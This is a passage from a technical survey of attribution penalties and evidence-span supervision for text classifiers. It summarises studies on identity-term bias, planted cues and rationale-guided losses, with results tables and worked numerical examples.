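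The group name would score 8. Plain occlusion skips the second step and keeps the original context. It measures reliance almost directly, except that it compares logits and leaves a gap in the sentence. Varying the context instead estimates what the word contributes regardless of its neighbours, so a penalty on this score still allows the classifier to react to the word in particular combinations.

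### Group names in toxic comments

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, penalised integrated gradients on identity terms, words such as "gay" and "lesbian". They trained a small convolutional network, which looks for patterns of two to four adjacent words, on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. Their loss compares each token's attribution $a_i$ with a target $t_i$:

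$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

The target was 0 for identity terms. For all other words it was the current attribution, so those words added nothing to the penalty.

The study's closest equivalent to deletion was a classifier whose input had every identity term replaced with the same placeholder. The tests used ordinary comments and artificial sentences made by inserting different identity terms into templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___". The last two rows of the table measure how unevenly errors fell across identity terms by summing the differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate.

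| | Ordinary training | Terms replaced | Penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1, all comments | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.752 |
| F1, comments with identity terms | 0.692 | 0.528 | 0.697 |
| Area under the ROC curve, artificial sentences | 0.885 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Unevenness of false alarms | 2.77 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Unevenness of missed toxic sentences | 3.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The artificial sentences test reliance on identity terms directly, because only the term changes. The probability of toxicity for "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, and for "I am straight" it was 0.144. Replacing identity terms necessarily removes the unevenness, because the classifier cannot tell the terms apart, but it lowered F1 on ordinary comments by 12 points. The penalty made the scores almost as even without that drop in F1. After ordinary training, two more epochs (passes through the training data) with the penalty corrected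 most of the classifier's unevenness.

The method increased training time from 1 minute to 30 when it estimated each integral from 50 points, and to 6 minutes when it used 10. To save time and keep the formal properties of the attribution, Liu and Avci did not use the penalty's gradient to update the word embeddings. The embeddings still changed as the rest of the network adapted. The nearest neighbours of "gay" had been swear words, but after training with the penalty, the nearest was the padding token, which has no meaning.

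Completeness also gives a positive target a clear meaning, which it lacks with the plain gradient. A target of 1 means the word should account for the whole rise in probability. Liu and Avci set this target for a list of toxic words and found a large gain in accuracy with 1% or 5% of the training data, but the gain faded as they added more. With so little data, a simple rule that labelled a comment toxic whenever it contained a listed word did even better.

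### Group names in hate speech

Brendan Kennedy, Xisen Jin and colleagues used sampling and occlusion in the 2020 paper *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They fine-tuned BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. They penalised the sum of $\phi(w)^2$ over the group names in each text. They picked 25 group names for Gab from the highest-weighted words of a bag-of-words classifier, and used 10 of these for Stormfront.

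False alarms were measured on *New York Times* articles that contain the listed words but no hate speech outside quotations. The comparison classifier was trained and tested on texts with those words removed. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| | F1, Gab | *Times* accuracy | F1, Stormfront | *Times* accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Words removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
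| Plain occlusion, $\lambda=0.1$ | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| Sampling and occlusion, $\lambda=0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Sampling and occlusion, $\lambda=1$ | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

A classifier that never predicted hate would score 100% on the articles, so those scores are informative only alongside F1. On Gab, the stronger penalty matched word removal on the articles and beat it by 3.3 points of F1. Plain occlusion did about as well as removal on both measures, which fits the idea that varying the context preserves useful combinations. On Stormfront, the F1 scores are too close to separate the methods, and only the gain on the articles stands out.

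The benefit did not carry over reliably from one forum to the other. For classifiers trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, the stronger penalty lowered F1 from 42.8 with ordinary BERT to 39.2. In the opposite direction, it raised F1 from 53.8 to 56.8. Word removal gave F1 scores of 39.1 and 55.3, respectively.

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments and partly confirmed the results. On Gab, the weaker penalty again had the best F1, 64.2 against 60.1 for BERT and 57.8 for word removal, but its accuracy on the articles was 74.6%, against 84.4% for word removal. On Stormfront, the stronger penalty slightly lowered accuracy on the articles, from 91.9% to 90.9%, where the original paper had found a gain of three points. On a new set of Twitter posts, it raised F1 from 51.6 to 66.4, compared with 49.4 for word removal. The penalty's advantage over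 word removal in detecting hate speech therefore looks fairly solid on Gab and Twitter, but the reduction in false alarms looks less solid.

Both occlusion penalties need only first derivatives. On Gab, an epoch took 5 minutes without a penalty, 13 with plain occlusion and 20 with sampling. To reduce computation, Kennedy and colleagues used five sampled contexts and a window of five words during training, but 20 contexts and a window of 20 words to analyse the finished classifier.

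### Planted words

Real group names leave some doubt about what a good classifier should do with them. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, removed that doubt by planting the cue themselves. They trained an LSTM on the film-review sentences of SST and penalised the absolute difference between each cue's contextual decomposition score and a target of zero. There were three versions of the training data:

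- The word "text" at a random place in every positive sentence, and "video" in every negative one. Neither word occurred elsewhere in the data.
- "The" and "a" swapped so that one appeared only in positive sentences and the other only in negative ones. This affected 27% of sentences.
- "He" and "she" swapped in the same way, in about 2% of sentences.

Accuracy on test sentences without the planted link rose from 56.6% to 75.4% for the inserted words, from 57.8% to 68.2% for the articles, and from 64.2% to 78.0% for the pronouns. The pronoun figures cover only test sentences that contain a pronoun.

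These are clear improvements in behaviour, but the study did not compare them with the effect of deleting the misleading words. Deleting "text" and "video" would restore the original sentences exactly, so the classifier would almost certainly reach its normal accuracy. An LSTM that Murdoch and colleagues trained on the same dataset scored 87.2%. The two networks differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but the penalty probably recovered only part of the accuracy that deletion would have. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a cue, but not that it is preferable to deletion when the cue is a word with no other use.

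An attribution that copes with saturation does not always make a better penalty. On Decoy MNIST, the digit images with grey squares, Rieger and colleagues reached 97.2% accuracy with contextual decomposition and 99.0% with the 2017 gradient loss. When they made the digit's colour the cue and inverted the colours for testing, contextual decomposition reached 31.0%, while the gradient loss stayed at 0.2%. Contextual decomposition has an advantage there because it scores a part separately from its interactions, and a single pixel shows colour while only groups of pixels show shape. It avoids second derivatives, but on Decoy MNIST it still took 17.1 seconds per epoch, compared with 11.2 for the gradient loss and 4.7 for no penalty. It saves time mainly when developers freeze a network's early layers and train only the last few.

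### Doing without a list

A list helps only with the words on it. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of an incomplete list. They trained BERT with the sampling-and-occlusion penalty on English tweets, some of them misogynistic, first with the full list and then without "woman" and "women". F1 for hateful tweets fell from 60.5 to 43.7, while ordinary BERT scored 70.2. The penalty therefore lowered this score even with the full list, although it made the classifier better at telling hateful from harmless sentences about the same group.

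Their alternative needs no list. In each layer of a transformer, a token's new representation is a weighted average over all tokens, and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ say how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. The method measures how evenly a token spreads its attention by the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

and rewards high entropy, averaged over tokens and added up over layers:

$$\mathcal{L} - \lambda\sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

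The idea is that a classifier which builds its representations from the whole sentence is less likely to base its decision on a single word. With four tokens, equal attention weights give the maximum entropy of 1.39, and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. In practice the range is much narrower, because the method averages the weights over the layer's parallel attention heads and passes them through a second softmax. If all the heads had those uneven weights, the entropy would be 1.28.

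On artificial sentences about women, the area under the ROC curve within each identity term averaged 71.0 for BERT, 78.1 with the list-based penalty and 80.1 with the entropy term. F1 on real English tweets was 70.8, about the same as for BERT. In Italian, every version of BERT scored between 45 and 49 on the artificial sentences, no better than guessing.

Later tests did not support the general claim. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) applied the entropy term to BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets of sexist or toxic comments, and measured how much the rate of positive predictions changed when they swapped the gender words in artificial sentences. By this measure, fairness fell in five of the six cases, with changes ranging from −3.3% to +0.3%. When they instead adjusted the entropy after training, more even attention helped BERT on all three datasets,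 but *less* even attention worked best for RoBERTa on two of them. Their explanation is that a wider context helps if the misleading words are nearby, but can make things worse if they are further away.

The same study found almost no gain from deleting gender words, with changes between −2.0% and +0.2%. It seems to have deleted them only from the training data, since a classifier could not have reacted to words missing from the test sentences. Kennedy and colleagues removed them from the test texts as well. BERT and RoBERTa already associate gender words with other language before fine-tuning, so removing the words from the fine-tuning data may leave those associations in place.

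### When zero is the wrong target

All the penalties above aim for an attribution of zero for words on a list of misleading terms, which is right only if the word should not affect the prediction. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier disregards an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. A target of zero would be just as wrong for a word like "not", which has high necessity.

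Rieger and colleagues found a similar problem outside text, in a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It wrongly marked 47% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network only changed these rates to 44% and 23%, because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. They then trained the network to give *more* weight to race and its interactions, and the rates fell to 39% and 20% with no loss of accuracy.

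Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, turn the objection into a method. Their example is a rating such as "8/10" in a film review. It can mislead if the rest of the review is negative, but if the wording is ambiguous it is useful evidence. They propose that the word's effect on the classifier should equal its effect on the correct label, $\tau$, meaning the average change in the label if someone added the word and left the rest of the text alone. For $m$ listed words, the loss is

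$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_j \big(f(X^j,1) - f(X^j,0) - \tau^j\big)^2$$

where $f(X^j,1)$ and $f(X^j,0)$ are the classifier's outputs with and without word $j$. The bracket compares reliance itself with a target, so no attribution method is involved. Setting $\tau^j$ to zero gives a penalty much like plain occlusion.

The hard part is estimating $\tau$, because positive reviews tend to contain both high ratings and words of praise. A classifier $g$ trained in the ordinary way credits the rating with some of the effect of the praise. Bansal and Sharma start from that classifier's estimate and add a correction:

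$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[g(X_i,1)-g(X_i,0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(Z_i)\,\big(Y_i - g(Z_i)\big)$$

$Z_i$ is the full text and $Y_i$ its label, so the last bracket is the classifier's error. A second model learns the weights $\alpha$, which are largest where the word's presence or absence is unexpected. For "kill" in online comments, sentences with other violent language had weights below 2, and sentences without such language had weights of about 6. Errors on the unusual texts therefore count for more, which helps separate the word's effect from that of the language it usually appears with. In a test with a known effect of 0.5, where the word went against the usual pattern in 5% of texts, the ordinary classifier's estimate was off by 0.17 and the corrected estimate by 0.015.

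For the main experiments, Bansal and Sharma replaced the penalty with extra training data because the penalty is harder to optimise. They copied each text, added or removed the word, and changed enough labels to produce the desired effect, $\tau$. Suppose 60% of the texts without the word are negative and $\tau$ is 0.3. Adding the word to all of them should raise the positive share from 40% to 70%, so half of the negative labels have to become positive.

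They tested BERT on IMDB film reviews, where the cues were ratings, and on toxic comments, where the cue was the word "kill". The groups in the table are again formed by label and cue.

| | IMDB: all | IMDB: group average | IMDB: worst group | "Kill": all | "Kill": group average | "Kill": worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 56.3 | 5.8 | 79.4 | 65.2 | 5.8 |
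| Word removed | 78.7 | 76.8 | 69.3 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 15.2 |
| Target zero | 89.3 | 68.0 | 33.3 | 78.9 | 65.9 | 11.6 |
| Target $\hat\tau$ | 89.4 | 63.4 | 15.3 | 79.7 | 66.3 | 10.1 |

The estimated target gives the highest overall accuracy on both datasets, but on IMDB its lead over a target of zero is negligible. The test reviews have the same correlation as the training reviews, so a classifier that follows the rating scores higher overall. Removing the rating lowers overall accuracy by ten points but raises worst-group accuracy from 5.8% to 69.3%. With the estimated target, the classifier still misclassifies about 85% of negative reviews with a high rating. A target of zero also leaves some reliance on the rating, probably because each edited copy counted only a tenth as much as an original text. The results support the claim that deletion discards useful information, but they do not show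 that the estimated effect is a better target than zero when the correlation is expected to break.

The estimate also depends on the labels being right. On the toxicity labels of CivilComments, it gave "gay" an effect of 0.22 and "black" an effect of 0.13, which Bansal and Sharma suggest may reflect prejudice among the annotators. A classifier trained towards those values would reproduce any such prejudice. They recommend setting the target to zero by hand for such words.

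## Evidence spans and the losses that make a classifier follow them

An evidence span is one or more consecutive words that a person marked as the reason for a text's label. In the positive review "A truly brilliant Spielberg film", a reader would probably mark "truly brilliant". Only the training texts need these marks, because the trained classifier takes just the text as input.

Marking an evidence span takes less knowledge than listing words to ignore, which requires knowing in advance what misleads the classifier. A reader marking a span needs only the reason for one label, and has usually found it while deciding on that label. *Saliency Learning* (Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues, 2019) adds that it is often unrealistic to declare any word in a text completely irrelevant, even a function word, whereas people can easily point to words that support a label.

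A classifier trained to use "brilliant" can still use "Spielberg" as well, and one trained not to use "Spielberg" can switch to another spurious cue. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising wrong reasons therefore need not teach the right ones. They trained image classifiers to tell foxes with triangular heads from cats with round heads, then tested them on bare triangles and circles. With 50 training images, accuracy was 58.7% from labels alone, 61.6% with the 2017 gradient penalty, and 77.2% with their own method, which pulls the network's internal features towards those it computes from the marked region. With 1,000 images, the gradient penalty did slightly worse than labels alone. These results are consistent with their argument but don't prove it, because the two methods differ in several other ways.

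### Treating every unmarked word as irrelevant

A developer could combine both instructions by building a mask from the spans, with a 1 for every unmarked word, and applying the input gradient penalty wherever the mask is 1. This is correct only if people mark all the evidence, which they rarely do. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, told their annotators to mark enough to be convincing and not to search for more. Four people marked the same film reviews, and their averages ranged from 5.0 to 11.4 spans per review. About 60% of the most thorough annotator's spans overlapped with none of the least thorough annotator's. A mask based on the sparser marks would penalise much of what another careful reader considered evidence.

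Three kinds of text cause trouble even for careful annotators.

Suppose one annotator marks "not worth seeing" in a negative review and another marks only "worth seeing". If the developer keeps only the words that both marked, "not" is left out of the evidence. A penalty that succeeded completely would then make the classifier ignore "not" and give "worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" the same probability. With equally many texts of each kind, the average cross-entropy could not fall below 0.69, the value for guessing. In practice, the cross-entropy loss would counteract the penalty, and "not" would probably keep some of its effect, but too little.

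In the data of Ghaeini and colleagues, the sentence "no blasphemy convict has ever been executed in the country" has only the word "executed" marked. The task is to detect sentences that mention an event, so this sentence counts even though it reports that no execution took place. The mark suits that task but would be misleading for a classifier meant to find executions that happened.

Sarcasm is difficult to annotate with evidence spans. In "Thanks to this film, I finally caught up on my sleep", no single word is negative. The criticism depends on knowing that people do not go to the cinema to sleep. If the annotator marks only "sleep", the classifier may learn that the word is negative everywhere. If the annotator marks the whole sentence, the mask is empty and the penalty does nothing. Mixed opinions are similarly difficult. One of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators marked "Even with its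 numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label, and another marked part of the same passage as a reason for a negative one.

Some labels depend on what the text lacks. For example, a comment may be labeled harmless because it contains no insult, so there is no evidence span to mark. The mask is then 1 everywhere, and the penalty becomes uniform smoothing, which treats spurious cues and evidence alike.

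Sentence pairs pose a subtler version of this problem. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with evidence spans, a pair is "neutral" if the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. For example, "A man plays a guitar" and "A man plays a guitar for his wife" are neutral because the first sentence does not mention a wife. However, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. Penalising all unmarked words would therefore treat the whole first sentence as irrelevant, even though adding "for his wife" to it would change the correct label.

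### Contrast examples in a support vector machine

Zaidan and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the marked words to matter and placing no such requirement on the others. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a text. Training finds the smallest weights that satisfy $y\,(w\cdot x) \ge 1$ for the training texts. Here $x$ is the vector of word features, $w$ is the vector of weights, and $y$ is the label, written as $+1$ or $-1$. Smaller weights give a wider gap between the two classes.

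For each marked span, they made a contrast example $v$ by deleting the span from the text. The classifier should be less sure of the label without this evidence, so they added the constraint

$$y\,(w\cdot x - w\cdot v) \ge \mu$$

where $\mu$ sets how large the difference has to be. Since the classifier is linear, the difference is simply the total weight of the deleted words. Suppose "truly" has a weight of 0.1, "brilliant" has 0.2 and $\mu$ is 0.5. The span contributes 0.3, which falls short by 0.2, so training tends to raise these weights. "Spielberg" occurs in both versions and cancels out, and the constraint puts no direct limit on its weight.

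Training can violate a constraint, but each violation adds a penalty to the training objective, as is standard for these classifiers. Dividing the constraint by $\mu$ gives it the same form as the constraint for ordinary texts, so standard software can use $(x-v)/\mu$ as an extra training example.

One of the paper's authors marked 1,800 film reviews, with 8.6 spans per review on average. The table shows accuracy on 200 other reviews.

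| Training reviews | No spans | Spans on half | Spans on all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 800 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| 1,600 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 |

Marking spans roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the other. At double the time, annotating 800 reviews with spans takes about as long as annotating 1,600 without them, and the 800 gave slightly higher accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%). The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain does not show whether the classifier relied less on spurious cues.

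The study also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. A classifier trained only on the spans did worse than one trained on everything except the spans, and both did worse than one trained on the full text. The spans-only classifier probably did worst partly because the spans are short, while the test reviews were complete. Still, the unmarked text evidently contained useful information.

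*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) replaced the constraints with a probability model of how an annotator who knows the right weights chooses what to mark, so the marks serve as evidence about those weights. The 2007 paper had suggested such a model partly because annotators lose patience and miss things, so the absence of a mark is weak evidence that a word is irrelevant.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

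Deleting a span also provides a way to measure its effect on a finished classifier. The standard definitions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with evidence spans. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the full text, $r$ the span alone, and $x\setminus r$ the text without the span. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

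Suppose a classifier gives "A truly brilliant Spielberg film" a positive probability of 0.95. It gives 0.93 for "truly brilliant" alone and 0.80 for the sentence without those words. Sufficiency is the drop from 0.95 to 0.93, which is only 0.02, so the span is almost enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures reliance on the whole span and is the drop from 0.95 to 0.80. This drop of 0.15 is also low, which means that other words, probably the director's name, can sustain the prediction without the span.

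The same formulas can test an attribution method if its highest-scoring words replace the span. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also point out that the spans people mark are usually sufficient but often not comprehensive, and for some datasets they collected a second set of spans that covers all the evidence.

Both measures feed the classifier text fragments unlike its training data, which makes the measures easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates this with a procedure that detects whether a text is complete. On a set of yes/no questions, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of gradient attributions from 0.03 to 0.73 without changing the classifier's F1 of 58.4.

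The measures can also become training losses. In *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023), one network picks out a fixed share of the words and another classifies the text, and the human marks help to train the first. The comprehensiveness loss is

$$\max\big(-m_c,\; \ell(x) - \ell(x\setminus r)\big) + m_c$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $m_c$ a margin. If the correct label has a probability of 0.9 on the full text and 0.6 without the chosen words, the difference in cross-entropy is −0.41. With a margin of 0.3 the loss is zero, and making the words matter even more brings no further benefit. This is close to the constraint of 2007, carried over to a neural network. A second loss of the same form rewards sufficiency.

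### Whether better spans help more

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested whether spans that are enough for the right prediction are also good spans to train on. They used 14 tasks from six datasets and four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They measured the sufficiency of the human-marked spans for an ordinary classifier, then trained another classifier with an added loss that pulled the last layer's attention towards the marked words.

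Training on the spans raised the average F1 in about half of the tasks: eight for ModernBERT, seven for Pythia, and six each for BERT and GPT-Neo. Most changes were small, but BERT's F1 at recognising arguments on topics absent from the training data rose by 14% from 0.69.

Sufficiency did not predict these gains. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency score and gain across the six datasets was −0.49. The negative sign is expected, since a lower score means a more sufficient span, but with only six data points the correlation was not significant ($p = 0.33$). For the other models it was weak or absent.

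For some models, individual texts showed the opposite pattern, and the classifier was more often right on texts with a high score, where the span alone did much worse than the full text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score mainly reflects how the rest of the text interacts with the span, and they rename it "contextual impact". But part of this pattern follows from the formula. The score is calculated for the correct label. In a task with two labels, it can therefore exceed 0.5 only if the full text gave the correct label a probability above 0.5, in which case the prediction was right. A score below −0.5 likewise requires a wrong prediction. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the spans.

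The study also compared two ways of merging marks from several annotators of hate speech: keeping every word that anyone marked, or only the words that all of them marked. The results do not favour either method. ModernBERT's F1 rose by 22% with the broader marks and by 14% with the narrower ones, but the larger gain started from a lower baseline. The ordinary classifiers, which used no marks and should have been equivalent, scored 0.499 in the comparison with broader marks and 0.547 in the other, so the final scores work out to about 0.61 and 0.62.

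### The general loss and its parts

Most evidence-guided training uses a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, D\big(a(x),\, e\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss, $a(x)$ the attribution, $e$ the target derived from the evidence span, and $D$ a distance between the two. A developer has to choose each part.

The attribution method must be differentiable and fast enough to run at every training step. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) uses three methods that qualify. One is top-layer attention, which takes the attention weights in the transformer's last layer, usually those the summary vector places on each token. Another is gradient-times-input, the dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding. Training on it requires second derivatives.

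Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. Each layer adds what a token draws from other tokens to what the token already held, so the method averages the attention matrix $A^{\ell}$ of each layer with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplies the results:

$$R = \tilde A^{L}\cdots\tilde A^{2}\tilde A^{1}, \qquad \tilde A^{\ell} = \tfrac12\,(A^{\ell} + I)$$

A two-layer example shows how rollout can differ from top-layer attention. In the first layer, the token "brilliant" puts 0.8 of its attention on "Spielberg" and 0.2 on itself, and all other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the summary token puts 0.9 on "brilliant" and 0.1 on "Spielberg", so top-layer attention makes the name look almost irrelevant. Rollout assigns 0.27 to "brilliant", 0.23 to "Spielberg" and the remaining 0.5 to the summary token. The name scores higher under rollout because, by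 the second layer, the position of "brilliant" already holds information about the name.

Evidence marks are zeros and ones, but attention weights add up to one, so Ferreira and colleagues divide each mark by the number of marked tokens to get the attention target. If two tokens are marked, each gets a target of 0.5 and all others get 0. In the film-review sentences of SST, spans cover 46% of the words on average. At that rate, each marked word in a 20-word sentence has a target of about 0.11. For gradient-times-input, which has no fixed sum, Ferreira and colleagues keep the zeros and ones.

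Dividing the target evenly among the marked words assumes that they all matter equally. It also gives every unmarked word a target of zero, which trains the classifier to ignore those words as well as to use the marked ones. This brings back the difficulties with negation and sarcasm. Texts without marks have no target and must be left out of the added loss.

Suppose row A shows the attention weights for "A truly brilliant Spielberg film", with the largest weight on "Spielberg". In row B, almost all the weight is on "brilliant".

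| | A | truly | brilliant | Spielberg | film |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Target | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Weights B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The mean absolute error averages the gaps between weight and target. For weights A it is

$$\frac{0.05+0.40+0.20+0.45+0.10}{5} = 0.24$$

and for weights B it is 0.19. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target, $\sum_i e_i \ln(e_i/a_i)$, includes only the marked words, because $e_i$ is zero for the rest. For weights A it is

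$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.10} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.30} = 0.80 + 0.26 = 1.06$$

and for weights B it is 1.36. The absolute error thus favours the weights that nearly ignore the name, while the KL divergence favours those in which the name dominates. The reason is the word "truly". The KL divergence grows without limit as the weight of any marked word approaches zero, so neglecting one marked word can cost more than relying on a spurious cue. That is a disadvantage if annotators mark generously.

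The total squared error is also lower for weights B, at 0.35 against 0.42. Of these three distances, only squared error depends on how the weight is spread over the unmarked words, because one large error adds more to the total than several small ones with the same sum.

An order loss is less strict. It requires only that each marked word score higher than every unmarked one. One version compares each marked word with the highest-scoring unmarked word:

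$$\sum_{i\ \text{marked}} \min\!\left(0,\; \frac{a_i}{\max_{j\ \text{unmarked}} a_j} - 1\right)^{2}$$

This gives 0.72 for weights A and 0.36 for weights B. An unmarked "not" could keep a weight of 0.4 without adding to the loss if the marked word had a weight of 0.5. Among these distances, the order loss therefore works best with incomplete marks.

Kamp and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats each word as a separate yes-or-no question with a target of 1 or 0. Attention weights sum to 1, so this loss cannot reach zero when a text has more than one marked word. With two marked words, the lowest possible loss, summed over the words, is 1.39.

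**Layers and heads.** Ferreira and colleagues average the attention weights over a layer's parallel heads before comparing them with the target. The loss is therefore the same whether every head gives a marked word 0.5 or half of the heads give it 1 and the others 0. When using plain attention, both they and Kamp and colleagues guide only the last layer, so the lower layers can still mix in information from unmarked words, as in the rollout example. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the choice of which layers and heads to guide could also be learned during training.

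Distances differ in scale, so a penalty weight $\lambda$ that suits one may be far too large for another. Ferreira and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100. As $\lambda$ rose, the distance fell towards its lowest achievable value and the cross-entropy increased. Top-layer attention moved towards the target even when $\lambda$ was small, while rollout needed a larger $\lambda$.

Developers usually pick the $\lambda$ that gives the best classification on held-out data, and this can leave the attribution far from its target. The table shows the mean absolute error on held-out film-review sentences.

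| Attribution | Trained on the distance alone | $\lambda$ chosen for classification | Bound on the distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top-layer attention | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Attention rollout | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.349 | 0.432 | 0.358 |

The last column shows an alternative that does not require a fixed $\lambda$. Ferreira and colleagues minimise the classification loss while constraining the distance to stay below a bound $b$, which they set close to the lowest achievable value. The weight on the distance is adjusted during training and rises while the distance exceeds $b$. If training succeeds, this guarantees a close match, but the classifier may lose accuracy as a result.

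Tao and Shokri also note that the gradients of the two losses can point in opposite directions and cancel, so the network's weights barely change. Their method alternates between the losses instead of adding them, and the steps that use the loss on the marks update only one added layer. They have tested it only on images.

### Saliency learning

Ghaeini and colleagues apply the idea to the input gradient. In the 2017 paper on gradient penalties, Ross and colleagues had advised against rewarding large gradients on relevant words, because no one knows how large they should be. Saliency learning sidesteps this objection by specifying only the sign:

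$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\sum_i \max\!\left(0,\; -Z_i\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is marked and 0 otherwise, $x_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of its embedding, and $f$ is the output for the label that the marks support. A marked word adds to the loss only if the entries of the gradient of $f$ with respect to its embedding have a negative sum, and the added loss is proportional to the size of that sum. Any positive sum, however small, adds nothing. Unmarked words also add nothing, so a text without marks has only the ordinary loss.

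The sum of the gradient's entries is a questionable attribution. It measures how the output would respond if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to adding, removing or replacing a word. For example, the entries of the gradient (0.3, −0.4) sum to −0.1, so the loss would push the sum up. But gradient-times-input is 0 for an embedding of (0.8, 0.6) and positive for (0.8, 0.2).

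The experiments used small convolutional networks and two tasks with ready-made marks. The first task was to detect whether a sentence mentions an event, and the marks were the words that name the event (datasets ACE and ERE). The second was to decide whether a sentence from a children's book contains the word missing from a query, and the mark was that word (CBT-NE for names and CBT-CN for common nouns). The loss covered the word embeddings and two later layers of the network, with $\lambda$ between 0.35 and 0.7. In each table cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for saliency learning.

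| | F1 | Marked words with a positive gradient (%) | Correct detections lost without the marked words (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACE | 71.3 / 73.0 | 61.6 / 99.3 | 32.6 / 40.9 |
| ERE | 85.8 / 86.6 | 51.6 / 99.8 | 15.4 / 19.1 |
| CBT-NE | 64.3 / 64.7 | 52.3 / 98.2 | 60.4 / 61.8 |
| CBT-CN | 42.8 / 43.1 | 47.8 / 99.1 | 57.4 / 60.4 |

The last column measures reliance, because it comes from deleting the marked words. Reliance rose on all four datasets, but by only 1 to 8 percentage points, while the share of marked words with a positive gradient rose from around half to nearly 100%. This gap is plausible because any positive sum satisfies the loss. A positive gradient also did not guarantee a correct answer. In the sentence about blasphemy convicts, "executed" was among the words with the largest gradients for both classifiers, but both missed the event.

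### Gradient supervision

A pair of texts can provide more information than a mark. Suppose someone edits a negative review as little as possible to make it positive. The changed words then show what the label depends on. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use such pairs to set the direction of the input gradient. If $x_i$ represents the negative version and $x_j$ the positive one, the loss is

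$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{g\cdot(x_j-x_i)}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's output at $x_i$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the edit. The added loss is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Only the direction matters, so no one has to decide how long the gradient should be.

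In the logistic classifier with one feature for "brilliant" and one for "Spielberg", the positive review contains both words and the edited negative version contains only "Spielberg", so the difference between their feature vectors is (1, 0). With weights (1, 2), the cosine between the gradient and this difference is $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$ and the loss is 0.55. With weights (3, 0), the loss is 0. Words that occur in both versions cancel out of the difference, much as they do in the contrast examples of 2007, but here the loss also penalizes any influence from those words, because that influence would turn the gradient away from the edit.

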